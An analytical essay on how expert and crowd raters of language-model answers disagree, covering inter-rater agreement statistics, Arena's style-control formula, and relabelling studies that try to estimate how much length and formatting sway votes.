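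Both groups of readers then compared a human passage with an AI one without being told which was which. Some chose the better-written passage. Others also saw the author's original passage and chose the closer imitation. The MFA writers served as the expert readers but never judged their own work.

In a second round, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o, training separate versions of it further on the complete works of 30 living authors.

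Chakrabarty and colleagues report the choices as odds ratios, which can make a preference look larger than it is. For writing quality, the MFA readers' ratio was 0.13 before fine-tuning. This compares the odds of choosing the AI passage with the odds of choosing the human one. With only two options, one is the inverse of the other, so the ratio is the square of the ordinary odds. If p is the chance of choosing the AI passage, then:

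odds ratio = (p / (1 − p))²

p = √(odds ratio) / (1 + √(odds ratio))

An odds ratio of 0.13 therefore means that MFA readers chose the AI passage about 27% of the time. Converting the other ratios gives these results:

| AI passage chosen for | MFA readers | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| Writing quality, before fine-tuning | 27% | 57% |
| Imitation of the author, before fine-tuning | 29% | 51% |
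| Writing quality, after fine-tuning | 58% | 70% |
| Imitation of the author, after fine-tuning | 74% | 80% |

Before fine-tuning, MFA readers and general readers preferred different writers, a reversal that carelessness alone can't produce. However, the general readers agreed with one another very little on writing quality, with a kappa of 0.08, compared with 0.41 among MFA readers. The general readers may have chosen carelessly or had very different tastes, and we can't tell which from one choice per reader on each pair.

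The imitation results suggest that judgments of style also depend on what readers can detect. General readers chose the human and AI imitations about equally often, even though they saw the author's original passage. MFA readers chose the human imitation 71% of the time and agreed with one another much more (0.58 compared with 0.10). They probably noticed features of the author's voice that most general readers missed.

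### When experts are stricter about style

"Style" is a poor name for whatever experts reject in the crowd's choices. Both passages in a pair followed the same content instructions, so they differed mostly in how they were written. The MFA readers had stronger and more consistent preferences about style than the general readers did.

Chakrabarty and colleagues ran the passages through Pangram, a program that estimates whether AI wrote a text. Before fine-tuning, MFA readers were less likely to choose passages that Pangram scored as more AI-like, but general readers were not. The density of clichés accounted for 16% of this effect, and clichés together with two other measured features of the writing accounted for 25%. The rest may be due to other features of the prose that MFA readers disliked, or they may have recognized the AI's work and marked it down for that reason, as physicians may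 have done with ChatGPT's medical answers.

The formula for a rater's choice needs adjusting for such cases because it uses a single number, S, for how much more appealing one answer's style is, which assumes that raters agree about what is appealing. If an ornate metaphor pleases a general reader and annoys a novelist, S is positive for one and negative for the other. Whether a pair counts as a conflict pair then depends on whose taste the researcher uses to decide which answer has the less appealing style.

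It seems reasonable to count good prose as part of the substance of fiction, just as an attractive layout can be part of what someone wants from a web page. But this doesn't support the idea that the expert–crowd gap measures the crowd's preference for style over substance. If prose quality is style, experts are responding to style too. If it is substance, the two groups disagree about substance, and no independent standard makes the experts right.

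*The Reader is the Metric* (2025) also found that readers of AI and human fiction valued different features. One group, made up largely of lay readers, cared about readability, sentence complexity and a varied vocabulary. These are preferences about writing and don't show that the readers were careless. Since the group also included some readers who weren't lay, professional status doesn't fully predict a reader's taste.

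The MFA readers' preferences also depended on the passages they saw. They chose AI writing more often than human writing after fine-tuning, when Pangram identified only 3% of the AI passages, compared with 97% before. The gap between the groups on writing quality fell from about 30 percentage points to 12. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), which analyzes majority votes instead of individual choices, reports a drop from 38.7 points to 6.7. A gap measured with one model's writing may therefore be a poor guide to the gap with another's.

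The MFA readers' taste may not represent that of experts in general. They were judging work by writers from similar programs, whose conventions they may have shared. They may also have read more carefully than the general readers, because they earned $75 for ten quality comparisons, while the general readers earned about $15 an hour.

These differences in taste can distort estimates made from mixed collections of preference labels. Based on the averages before fine-tuning, an MFA reader and a general reader would choose different passages for writing quality in about 53% of pairs if their choices were otherwise unrelated. If a tenth of a company's pairs were fiction like this, and experts and crowdworkers disagreed on 20% of the rest, the overall disagreement rate would be about 23%, and nearly a quarter of the disagreements would come from fiction. Replacing the crowd's labels with the experts'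 would fix some factual mistakes, but it would also train the model to match MFA readers' taste in fiction.

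## How far experts agree with one another

The MFA readers agreed with one another much more than the general readers did, but two MFA readers still often chose different passages. Physicians, dietitians and lawyers also disagree among themselves. If a company finds that crowdworkers disagree with its experts on a third of pairs, it needs to know how often two experts would disagree on those pairs, because only disagreement beyond that rate is evidence about expertise.

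### Measures of agreement

Percent agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same label. Cohen's kappa corrects this for the matches that chance would produce:

kappa = (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

High percent agreement between two experts may mean little more than that both usually prefer the same model. Suppose they agree on 73% of their choices between two models' answers. If each expert picks either model half the time, they would agree on 50% by chance, and kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is 0.46. If both pick the newer model's answer 80% of the time, chance agreement rises to 68% and kappa falls to 0.16.

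Researchers often measure agreement on scores with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the answers and not from the raters. The ICC is low if some raters are stricter than others or score erratically. It is also low if the answers are all about equally good, because little of the variation then comes from the answers.

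### Dietitians and psychologists

Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, recruited ten registered dietitians and ten clinical psychologists. For each of 25 questions from their own field, the experts chose the better overall of two answers, one by GPT-4o and one by the older GPT-3.5-turbo. The dietitians agreed with one another 75% of the time and the psychologists 72%, or 73% across both fields. If these are averages over pairs of experts, about 84% of the experts preferred the same answer to a typical question, since two experts would then agree with probability 0.84² + 0.16² = 0.73.

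When the experts explained their choices, many objected to inaccurate or harmful advice, such as a suggested diagnosis based on a few vague symptoms. Other reasons had little to do with accuracy. One psychologist praised a short answer because too much information might worry a reader with obsessive-compulsive disorder, while another chose an answer because it explained a therapy more thoroughly. So psychologists could agree on the facts and still disagree about how much a patient should read.

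In a follow-up, ten lay users per field judged the same pairs. Szymanski and colleagues compared each group's choices with GPT-4's, but not with the other group's. In dietetics, the lay users matched GPT-4 on 80% of choices and the dietitians on 64%, so they differed from it on 20% and 36%. If those choices overlapped as much as possible, the two groups disagreed with each other on 16% of choices, and if they didn't overlap at all, on 56%. Agreement between the groups could therefore be anywhere from 44% to 84%. Dietitians agreed with one another only 75% of the time, so they may have agreed with lay users much less often than with one another, or just as often.

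### Subtracting the expert baseline

Suppose that experts agree with one another on 73% of pairs, as in that study, and with crowdworkers on 65%, an invented figure.

expert–crowd disagreement: 100 − 65 = 35 points

expert–expert disagreement: 100 − 73 = 27 points

excess over the expert baseline: 35 − 27 = 8 points

If the company replaced the crowdworker with another expert, 27 of the 35 points would remain. The other 8 include missed errors and careless clicks, so style doesn't account for all of them.

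The 8 points also understate how much individual raters differ. Suppose each pair has one answer that most experts would choose, and each rater departs from it independently, at the same rate for every pair. An expert then picks that answer 84% of the time and a crowdworker 72%, a gap of 12 points. At those rates, an expert and a crowdworker agree 65% of the time (0.84 × 0.72 + 0.16 × 0.28 = 0.65). The disagreement rate misses some of the gap because an expert and a crowdworker sometimes both depart from the usual answer and so agree with each other.

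Under these assumptions, two crowdworkers would agree about 60% of the time. If they did, they would look like noisier versions of the experts, and pooling their votes would help. If they agreed 75% of the time instead, they would share a leaning that the experts lack, perhaps toward bold text or a common misconception, and pooling more votes would reinforce it. A company that already collects several crowd labels per pair can check this without collecting more.

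Subtracting experts' disagreement with one another from their disagreement with crowdworkers requires both groups to judge the same pairs under the same instructions, with at least two experts on each pair. BigCodeArena meets most of these conditions, and the difference there is zero because its experts agreed with the original voters as often, on average, as with each other. Wu and Aji's planted-error experiment has no figure for disagreement among experts to subtract.

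### Three psychiatrists and 360 answers

Agreement was much lower when psychiatrists scored single answers. For *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) wrote messages from invented users with problems such as suicidal thoughts, psychosis and ADHD. Four models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet, each answered 90 of them. Three certified psychiatrists practised with the scoring guide for 90 minutes, then scored all 360 answers from 1 to 5 on eight factors without knowing which model wrote each one.

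| Factor | ICC, one psychiatrist | ICC, average of three |
|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and ethical disclaimers | 0.087 | 0.223 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 0.366 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 0.406 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.434 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.204 | 0.435 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.507 |
| Actionability and encouragement | 0.274 | 0.532 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.556 |

Jafari and colleagues follow the convention that an ICC below 0.40 is poor and one of 0.75 or more is excellent. The psychiatrists agreed poorly even on correctness, which here meant conformity with clinical evidence. If one rater's ICC is r, the average of n raters has an ICC of nr / (1 + (n − 1)r), so reaching 0.75 would take 12 psychiatrists for correctness and 32 for boundaries.

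Jafari and colleagues report that psychiatrists disagreed most about suicide and self-harm. Their scores deviated from one another by an average of 0.598 points on answers that might support suicidal thoughts and 0.566 on those about self-harm, compared with 0.461 for ADHD. Answers that might reinforce hallucinations had the highest average, by a small margin, at 0.602. The difference between suicide and ADHD is statistically significant but amounts to only about a seventh of a point on a five-point scale.

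In interviews after the scoring, the three psychiatrists described different clinical philosophies. The first began by asking whether an answer could hurt someone, and was lenient toward answers that couldn't. The second cared most about whether the person would go on to seek help, and counted a safe but cold answer as a failure. The third stressed cultural context and gave high marks for boundaries only if the model reminded users that it was an AI and not a professional. This psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2 for boundaries, including 163 of the 170 that the first psychiatrist scored 4.

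The explanation is convincing for boundaries, because carelessness is unlikely to produce the same score 332 times. It is less certain for the other factors, because each psychiatrist scored each answer only once and nobody knows how much their scores would have changed on a second reading. The paper is also inconsistent about the harm scores. It describes 5 as the best score on every factor, but interprets the third psychiatrist's high harm scores as a sign that the answers seemed more dangerous.

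These coefficients also fall when one rater is stricter than another. A psychiatrist who scores every answer one point lower than a colleague would still choose the same answer in every pair, so these three might agree more in their preference labels than they did in their scores. But they would probably rank some answers differently, because one psychiatrist's scores for empathy and boundaries were strongly correlated (0.90), while another's were nearly unrelated (0.05).

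### Attorneys' choices and rubric scores

*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared choices with scores directly, using 51 attorneys with a median of ten years' experience. The 30 tasks, such as drafting a closing checklist for a stock purchase, came from the legal AI company Harvey. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the answers, following instructions to produce "excellent", "good" or "intermediate" work on six qualities at once, including analytical depth, precision and completeness. Nobody planted false statements in the answers, so the experiment is more a test of how attorneys respond to thoroughness and reasoning than of how they respond to correctness.

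The attorneys alternated between choosing the better answer in each pair and scoring answers against a rubric, an expert-written checklist with points for each item. Their choices ranked the three levels almost exactly as intended, with an average rank correlation of 0.908, compared with 0.150 for their rubric scores.

Both figures pool about 17 judgments for each comparison. A single choice favored the higher level 66.9% of the time, and a single comparison of rubric scores did so 54.2% of the time. If 17 attorneys judged independently and each was right 67% of the time, their majority would be right about 93% of the time. The 0.908 is therefore high largely because so many attorneys' choices were pooled. Pooling improved the rubric results less, perhaps because the rubrics measured the wrong things. When answers from different levels were compared on a single checklist item, they earned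 the same points about three-quarters of the time.

*SoK* (2026), a review of methods for grading legal answers, objects that the six qualities varied together and that nobody had validated the rubrics against graded answers. Real answers differ in which issues they cover, and rubrics record those differences well. The large advantage for choices may not hold for a memo that is thorough but imprecise.

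Length is a further problem, because the higher-level answer was also the longer one in 99.3% of pairs. The votes of MOOVE's clinicians had a similar ambiguity, but Yang and colleagues tested it. They had Claude write new lower-level answers that were longer than the excellent ones, and 12 of the attorneys judged 300 of their earlier pairs again with these replacements. The share choosing the excellent answer fell from 70.3% to 43.7%. Suppose length adds L points to the excellent answer's share when it is longer and subtracts L when it is shorter, and Q is the advantage from everything else:

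50 + Q + L = 70.3

50 + Q − L = 43.7

This gives L = 13.3 and Q = 7.0, so about two-thirds of the excellent answers' advantage over chance was associated with length. Q is imprecise and could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 13 points. L also combines style with completeness, as length usually does. Still, a shared response to length can produce agreement among experts, or between experts and an intended ranking.

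More experienced attorneys followed the intended order less closely. Those with four to seven years of practice chose the higher level 74% of the time, compared with 56% for those with at least 20 years. The senior attorneys may have been less impressed by length or wanted something else from the work. The senior group had only seven attorneys, so the difference could also reflect a few people's habits.

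In the experiment, two attorneys favored the same level 55.3% of the time, about as often as two people would if each independently favored the higher level 67% of the time. The attorneys also nearly always read different versions of the answers, so their agreement rate isn't an expert baseline like the dietitians' 75%.

### Noise and differences in values

In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) studied expert disagreement by trying to make a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, reproduce individual experts' scores. The nine experts, three from language-technology research and six from the IT industry, had scored business proposals that AI systems generated from patents. The researchers gave the model examples, trained it further or edited its internal weights. With the best method for each expert, the model matched that expert's exact score between 23% and 46%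 of the time.

The experts described in a questionnaire how they decided on scores. Adding these criteria to a description of the expert's background made the edited model less accurate for seven of the nine experts. Lin and colleagues suggest that experts rely on knowledge they can't easily put into words, or that they rationalized their scores afterward. The psychiatrists' interviews could have the same weakness. Accuracy also varied by criterion, averaging 36% for technical validity and 4% for innovativeness, which depends more on outside knowledge and personal judgment. A stronger model might have done better. The study doesn't report how often the experts agreed with one another.

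It does include a small test of whether the experts agreed with themselves. They rescored some proposals about three months later, and only 37.5% of the scores stayed the same. Another 37.5% rose by one point, and 25% fell by one point. These percentages are all multiples of 12.5%, so the test may have covered very few scores.

Showing experts the same pairs twice is a good way to tell noise from lasting differences between them. Suppose two psychologists agree on 73% of pairs. If each repeats her own earlier choice only 73% of the time, noise is enough to explain their disagreement, but if each repeats it 95% of the time, most of the disagreement comes from lasting differences.

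A lasting disagreement may still be about facts, for example if one psychologist knows of a drug's side effect and the other doesn't. Discussion can settle such cases, as it did many of the disagreements between Nahum's two researchers. Jafari and colleagues doubt that discussion would have helped their psychiatrists agree, because one of them would have had to give up a defensible clinical philosophy. They also warn that longer discussion may produce conformity instead of independent judgment.

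Averaging experts' scores cancels noise, but when the experts have different values, it can produce a score that none of them would give. For example, if one psychiatrist gives a 4 for boundaries and another gives a 2, the average is 3. Scores from more psychiatrists would give a more precise estimate of the mix of views in the profession, but would not resolve the disagreement.

Suppose psychiatrists compare two answers that are identical except that one reminds the user it comes from an AI. If 60% always prefer the answer with the reminder and 40% always prefer the one without it, a majority label omits the preference of the 40%. A reward model trained on the individual labels would learn to score the answer with the reminder higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. It would learn the same difference if every psychiatrist were nearly indifferent and chose the reminder 60% of the time.

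Jafari and colleagues recommend asking experts to state their clinical approach before they start and keeping ratings from different approaches separate. This would also make comparisons with crowdworkers fairer. Because 40% of these psychiatrists rejected the reminder, it would be a mistake to count a crowdworker's rejection of it as a preference for style over correctness.

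## Estimates of the style share in crowd votes

Researchers can estimate how much style affects crowd votes without experts, either by fitting a formula with terms for length and formatting to the votes, or by rewriting the answers in another style and seeing which choices change. If expert relabelling measures the same effect, it should give a similar estimate. Arena's votes are useful for checking this because several teams have analyzed or relabelled them.

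### Style terms in Arena's ranking

In August 2024, many people wondered why the small model GPT-4o-mini ranked so high on Chatbot Arena and Claude so low. LMSYS, the research group that then ran the site, suspected length and formatting. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes how the group added both to the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄))

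Here a and b are the models' strengths, as before. Each z is the difference between the two answers in one feature (length, lists, headers or bold text), and each γ is that feature's weight. The fitting procedure estimates the strengths and weights together, so a model gets less credit for wins that the length and formatting of its answers can explain.

The differences are relative, calculated as (A − B)/(A + B), where A and B are the values for the two answers. A gap of 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) gives 0.33 when the answers have 40 and 20 tokens, but only 0.02 when they have 520 and 500. LMSYS then normalized these values. The percentages below assume that it divided them by their standard deviation, as is usual, and that the two answers are otherwise evenly matched.

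| Feature | Weight, all four features | Chance of winning with one standard deviation more | Weight, formatting only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 56.2% | Not included |
| Lists | 0.031 | 50.8% | 0.111 |
| Headers | 0.024 | 50.6% | 0.044 |
| Bold text | 0.019 | 50.5% | 0.056 |

Length affects crowd votes far more than formatting does. When LMSYS left length out of the formula, the weight for lists more than tripled. Longer answers tend to have more lists, so that weight then included some of the effect of length.

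A weight of 0.249 equals about 43 points on the Elo scale (0.249 × 400 / ln 10). Only 31 points separated first and tenth place in October 2026, so a modest preference for longer answers can change the ranking considerably. When the formula included all four features, the top model stayed first, GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th to 11th, Grok-2-mini fell from 6th to 18th, and Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

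Such changes in rank are a poor measure of how many votes style decides. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) found in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* that removing a very small fraction of the votes can change which models rank at the top. A model can therefore drop several places even if style decided few of its votes. A stable ranking, like MedArena's, does not mean that style decided few votes either.

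The weights give a more direct estimate of the style share, meaning the share of labels that would flip if both answers had the same length and formatting. Between evenly matched models, an answer one standard deviation longer wins 56 votes in 100 instead of 50, so length decides about 6 of them. The average difference in length is probably nearer 0.8 standard deviations, which lowers the figure to about 5. Adding up all four weights gives an upper limit of about 8 votes in 100, because it assumes that the longer answer always has more lists, headers and bold text too.

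### Why 5% could be too high or too low

The estimate would be too high if voters chose longer answers for their content. LMSYS gives the example of a reasoning question, where an answer that explains each step is longer and better. The formula has no term for completeness or correctness, so the weight for length includes some of the value of that explanation. Adjusting the ranking for length would then penalize a model for explaining its answers. LMSYS acknowledged this problem and said it hoped to run randomized trials.

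The estimated style share would be too low if voters had opposite tastes. If half of them liked lists and the other half disliked them just as much, lists could decide many votes and still have a weight of zero, because the formula estimates only the average preference.

The four features also leave out tone. In April 2025, *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* from LMArena (Arena's name at the time) added the number of emojis and five categories of tone, from very negative to very positive, to the formula. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a language model, assigned the categories. The weight for length hardly changed, at 0.238. A very positive tone had a weight of 0.029, a neutral tone −0.026 and a negative tone −0.043. Emojis had almost no effect once tone was in the formula (−0.004).

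Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. These win rates are not adjusted for which model wrote the answer or how long it was, which may be part of why the effect looks much larger. Tone can also coincide with mistakes that could lose the vote on their own. In LMArena's example of a negative tone, the chatbot tells the user there was no need to mention that Sally is a girl, then works out that she has seven sisters when she has one.

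An experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking after this adjustment. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena said Meta should have made clearer that it had customized this version to appeal to human raters. A company can train a model to be cheerful, so it makes sense to adjust for cheerfulness even if its average weight is small.

None of the five categories measures confidence. An answer that gives the paracetamol limit as 6 grams in a flat, certain tone would count as neutral. In Hosking and colleagues' experiment, a more authoritative tone made crowdworkers miss more errors. A formula without a term for confidence can't include that effect unless confident answers are also longer or more cheerful.

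### Later versions and a second platform

Arena still uses style control, and LMArena has published its code, so outsiders can refit the formula to the votes the company releases. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that in August 2025 the company went back to the plain Bradley–Terry formula for its search ranking, because style affected those votes differently from votes on ordinary chat. A single style share for all of Arena's votes would hide such differences.

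In May 2026, Arena began counting votes from ordinary chats in which the site had offered the user a comparison. These voters favored the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the conversation. Arena added a term for each bias. Neither bias has anything to do with correctness, and an answer's position on the screen isn't part of its style either.

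Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a similar ranking, based on votes by users of the company's own chat application. An answer 2,000 tokens shorter than its competitor won 20% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. If the side of the screen an answer appeared on didn't affect votes, the remaining 13% were ties, and the longer answer won 77% of the votes that had a winner. These figures are not adjusted for the models' strength, so longer answers may have won partly because better models tend to write them.

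Among Scale AI's users, 88.6% had a college degree and 56.6% had an advanced or professional one. These voters weren't necessarily experts on the topics they asked about, but education alone doesn't seem to remove the preference for long answers.

Users also tended to prefer answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests that users may associate the wait with more careful thought, or that the formula may omit some other feature that slower answers share. If an omitted feature explains the effect of loading time, one could also explain the effect of length.

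### Errors and style in the same formula

Arena's formula has no term for errors, so it can't show how voters weigh them against style. Li and colleagues included both errors and style. They sampled about 5,200 Arena votes, divided them by type of request, and had GPT-4-Turbo rate the answers on most of the 29 properties they studied. For each property, they recorded only which answer was ahead, or that the two were level. They fitted a logistic regression to the votes for each type of request.

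When two answers were otherwise equal, the one with fewer severe errors won 63% of the time. The one with fewer moderate errors won 52% of the time, and the one with fewer minor errors won 49%, which is no advantage. These figures are averages over all types of request.

The order of the weights depended on the type of request. For questions about knowledge, avoiding severe errors had the largest weight, followed by length. For casual conversation and questions about values, length came first, then friendliness, then avoiding severe errors. For requests for advice, voters most favored answers rich in information, then long and well-formatted ones. Voters therefore seem to care most about correctness on requests that leave the most room for error, as some of the professionals' votes also suggested.

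Because information has its own term here, the weight for length is closer to a pure style effect than in Arena's formula. But GPT-4-Turbo rated information only from 0 to 3, so two answers could both score 3 even if one covered more, and the difference would count toward length.

The weights for errors probably understate how much voters care about correctness. Voters can't penalize errors they don't notice, and minor errors are the easiest to miss. GPT-4-Turbo may also have marked some errors that weren't there. When four of the authors checked a sample, they agreed with 85.1% of the errors it had marked. Random mistakes in the marking would weaken the measured link between errors and votes and make style look more important by comparison.

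Li and colleagues also asked GPT-4-Turbo which answers it preferred. It chose the answer with fewer severe errors 76% of the time, and they conclude that people are less sensitive to errors. However, the comparison favors GPT-4-Turbo because it also decided what counted as an error. A human voter who disagreed with it about a fact would appear insensitive to errors.

Voters also disliked answers that mentioned the model's limits. They may prefer confidence, but these statements often come with a refusal, and a user who wanted an answer has good reason to vote for the other response.

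### Rewriting the answers

Testing the same answer rewritten in different styles removes much of this uncertainty, but there is little such evidence for preference labels. LMSYS cites *Humans or LLMs as the Judge?* as one of the studies suggesting that people may be biased toward "pretty" answers, but Arena's own adjustment relies on votes for unaltered answers. Adding irrelevant neuroscience to an explanation is similar to a rewriting test, though in the clearest versions people scored single explanations rather than choosing between two.

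In an experiment that comes close, Li and colleagues instructed four models to write answers with either the three properties a judge liked most for that type of request or the three it liked least. Two of the researchers then compared these answers with GPT-4-Turbo's ordinary answers to 80 questions.

| Model | Wins with no instruction | Wins with most-liked properties | Wins with least-liked properties |
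|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 35% | 38.75% | 32.5% |
| Qwen 72B | 28.75% | 28.75% | 23.75% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 23.75% | 25% | 3.75% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 50% | 50% | 35% |

Each of the 80 questions is worth 1.25 percentage points, so a model gained between 0 and 3 questions when asked for the most-liked properties and lost between 2 and 16 when asked for the least-liked ones. Making the answers less appealing was much easier than making them more appealing, perhaps because the models already wrote in a style that people like.

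These changes can't be attributed to style alone, because the instructions also affected the content. The most-liked properties included richer information and fewer severe errors, and the least-liked often included admitting limits. An instruction to admit limits may have led GPT-3.5-Turbo to answer fewer questions. With two judges from the research team and only 80 questions, the smaller differences could also be due to chance.

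Language models are not a safe substitute for human judges in such tests. The most-liked properties raised GPT-4-Turbo's share of wins from 50% to 82% when GPT-3.5-Turbo was the judge, but didn't change its share when humans judged.

A proper test would also have to subtract the choices that change when people see the same unaltered pair twice. Researchers could instead show the two versions to different people, so that nobody remembers an earlier choice, but they would see only the net change. If the change in style would move 12 people in 100 toward answer A and 4 toward answer B, A's share would rise by 8 points, even though style affected 16 choices.

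Even careful rewriting can change what an answer tells the reader. Deleting "I'm not certain" from an answer about a drug dose removes a useful warning, and turning numbered steps into a paragraph can make them harder to follow. Such changes would make the estimated style share too high. The estimate would be too low if the rewrite changed only the formatting and kept the confident tone.

### Relabelling Arena's votes

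For the original Chatbot Arena paper, Chiang and colleagues had Berkeley graduate students relabel battles the crowd had voted on, each between GPT-4-Turbo and a weaker model (Llama-2-13B or GPT-3.5-Turbo). The crowd's vote matched a student's choice in 72% to 83% of battles, depending on the student and the models. Two students agreed with each other in 79% to 90%.

The crowd and the students disagreed on 17% to 28% of pairs, while two students disagreed with each other on 10% to 21%. Chiang and colleagues put the difference at 5 to 10 percentage points. If that difference comes mostly from mistakes and missed errors, as they believed, only a small part of the disagreement between the crowd and the students could be a preference for style that the students didn't share. A style preference that both groups shared would not appear in these figures.

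Surge AI reports a much larger gap. In its December 2025 essay *LMArena is a cancer on AI*, the company argues that Arena's voters skim the answers for two seconds and reward length, formatting and emojis over accuracy. It says it analyzed 500 votes and disagreed with 52% of them.

If Surge chose the 500 votes at random, the margin of error is about four points either way. The essay's main text doesn't explain how Surge chose the votes, who the raters were, or how many people judged each pair. It also doesn't mention whether the raters knew how the user had voted or which models had written the answers. Raters who had seen the original vote and were looking for bad votes would probably have found more of them.

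The meaning of the 52% disagreement rate also depends on which options the raters had. If they could choose only A or B, two people choosing at random would disagree about as often, and Arena's votes would be nearly worthless by Surge's standard. That is hard to reconcile with the agreement that Chiang and colleagues found. If raters could also choose a tie or "both are bad", as Arena's voters can, people choosing at random would disagree 75% of the time, so a rate of 52% would indicate modest agreement.

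Some of the difference between the two studies may come from the models. GPT-4-Turbo was clearly better than Llama-2-13B, so the better answer was often easy to pick. By 2025, the leading models were closer in quality, and more votes were between two good answers. Without a second opinion on each pair, we can't know how often Surge's raters would have disagreed.

Surge gives two examples, and at least one is convincing. A voter preferred an answer claiming that a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one. The round pan has an area of about 64 square inches and the rectangular one 117. Surge writes that the voter chose this answer because it looked more confident, but we can't tell that from the vote alone, and the voter may not have done the arithmetic.

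Surge sells training data and evaluations, so it benefits if companies lose confidence in free public votes. *Neutrality Built Into Arena's Model*, an analysis by Sacra, which researches private companies, notes that public benchmarks help companies like Surge sell such products. Chiang and colleagues also had an interest, since they were checking votes on their own site. These interests don't make either figure wrong, but readers have less information to check Surge's.

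Two of Surge's other claims are doubtful. It lists emojis among the easiest ways to climb the ranking, but in LMArena's formula they had almost no effect beyond the effect of tone. It also writes that Arena has no quality control, but Arena had started removing votes from users with statistically unusual voting patterns in September 2025. That filter is meant to catch people who vote arbitrarily, and would probably not catch someone who reads both answers and misses the error.

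*Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (Zhao, Rush and Goyal) shows that apathetic or malicious voters on an open site can make its ranking unreliable even when they cast only 10% of the votes. Experts who relabelled these arbitrary votes would disagree with many of them, but not because of style.

Arena's "Expert" ranking, introduced in November 2025, doesn't solve this problem. It uses votes on the 5.5% of prompts that are most specific and require the deepest reasoning. People who write such prompts may well know more about the subject than the average voter, but Arena selects the prompts and does not check voters' qualifications.

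### Asking why raters disagreed

Researchers can also read the pairs on which raters disagreed and try to work out why. In *Diverging Preferences* (2024), the researchers developed a list of causes from 100 such pairs in each of two datasets. Three of them then classified another 50 pairs from each dataset to check whether they agreed on the causes.

Annotators often disagreed because the request was unclear and each answer addressed a different but reasonable interpretation of it. Style, in which the researchers include formatting and level of detail, was another common cause. Annotators also disagreed about refusals, for example when a model declined a request for safety reasons.

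Two pharmacists would disagree about the best answer to an unclear request as easily as a pharmacist and a layperson would. If someone asks how much paracetamol is safe without giving an age, one rater may prefer an answer that gives the adult limit, and another may prefer one that asks the patient's age. An expert relabelling such a vote would often disagree with it, even though neither rater had made a mistake or been influenced by style.

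The classification is also a poor guide to the style share. The researchers count the amount of detail as style, although much of that detail makes an answer more complete, so style looks more common than it is. They examined only pairs on which raters disagreed, which leaves out pairs where style, such as bold headings, led every rater to choose the same answer.

### Whether the methods agree

The available figures for Arena's votes are far apart.

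| Method | Figure | Votes it refers to |
|---|---|---|
| Style terms (LMSYS weights) | About 5%, at most 8% | Would change if length and formatting were equal |
| Relabelling (Chiang and colleagues) | 17% to 28% | Differ from a graduate student's choice |
| The same, minus disagreement between students | 5 to 10 points | Excess over the expert baseline |
| Relabelling (Surge AI) | 52% | Differ from Surge's choice |

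The first and third rows are similar, probably by coincidence, since they refer to different votes. Suppose a user can't tell which of two answers is right and chooses the longer one, which happens to be correct. The vote belongs in the first row because length decided it, but a student would make the same choice and record no disagreement. If two answers are equally long and well formatted, and the user misses an error in one of them, the student would disagree even though length and formatting did not affect the vote.

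Expert relabelling therefore gives the same answer as the other methods only by chance. It overestimates the style share when raters miss errors, click carelessly or interpret an unclear request differently. It underestimates the share when experts like the same style as the crowd, or when style leads the crowd to the correct answer. As in the example of the four crowds, these overestimates and underestimates don't reliably cancel out.

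Relabelling would be more informative if researchers also recorded which answer was longer. Suppose experts disagree with the crowd on 25 of 100 pairs. If the crowd chose the longer answer in 13 of those 25, length probably had little to do with the disagreement. If it chose the longer answer in 20 and the shorter one in 5, length may account for about 15 of the disagreements, assuming the other 10 split evenly between longer and shorter answers.

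Surge could do this for the roughly 260 votes it disputes without collecting new labels. The result would still not separate style from completeness, and it wouldn't show whether the crowd liked long answers or the experts disliked them. To find out, researchers could shorten the longer answers without removing information and ask both groups to choose again.
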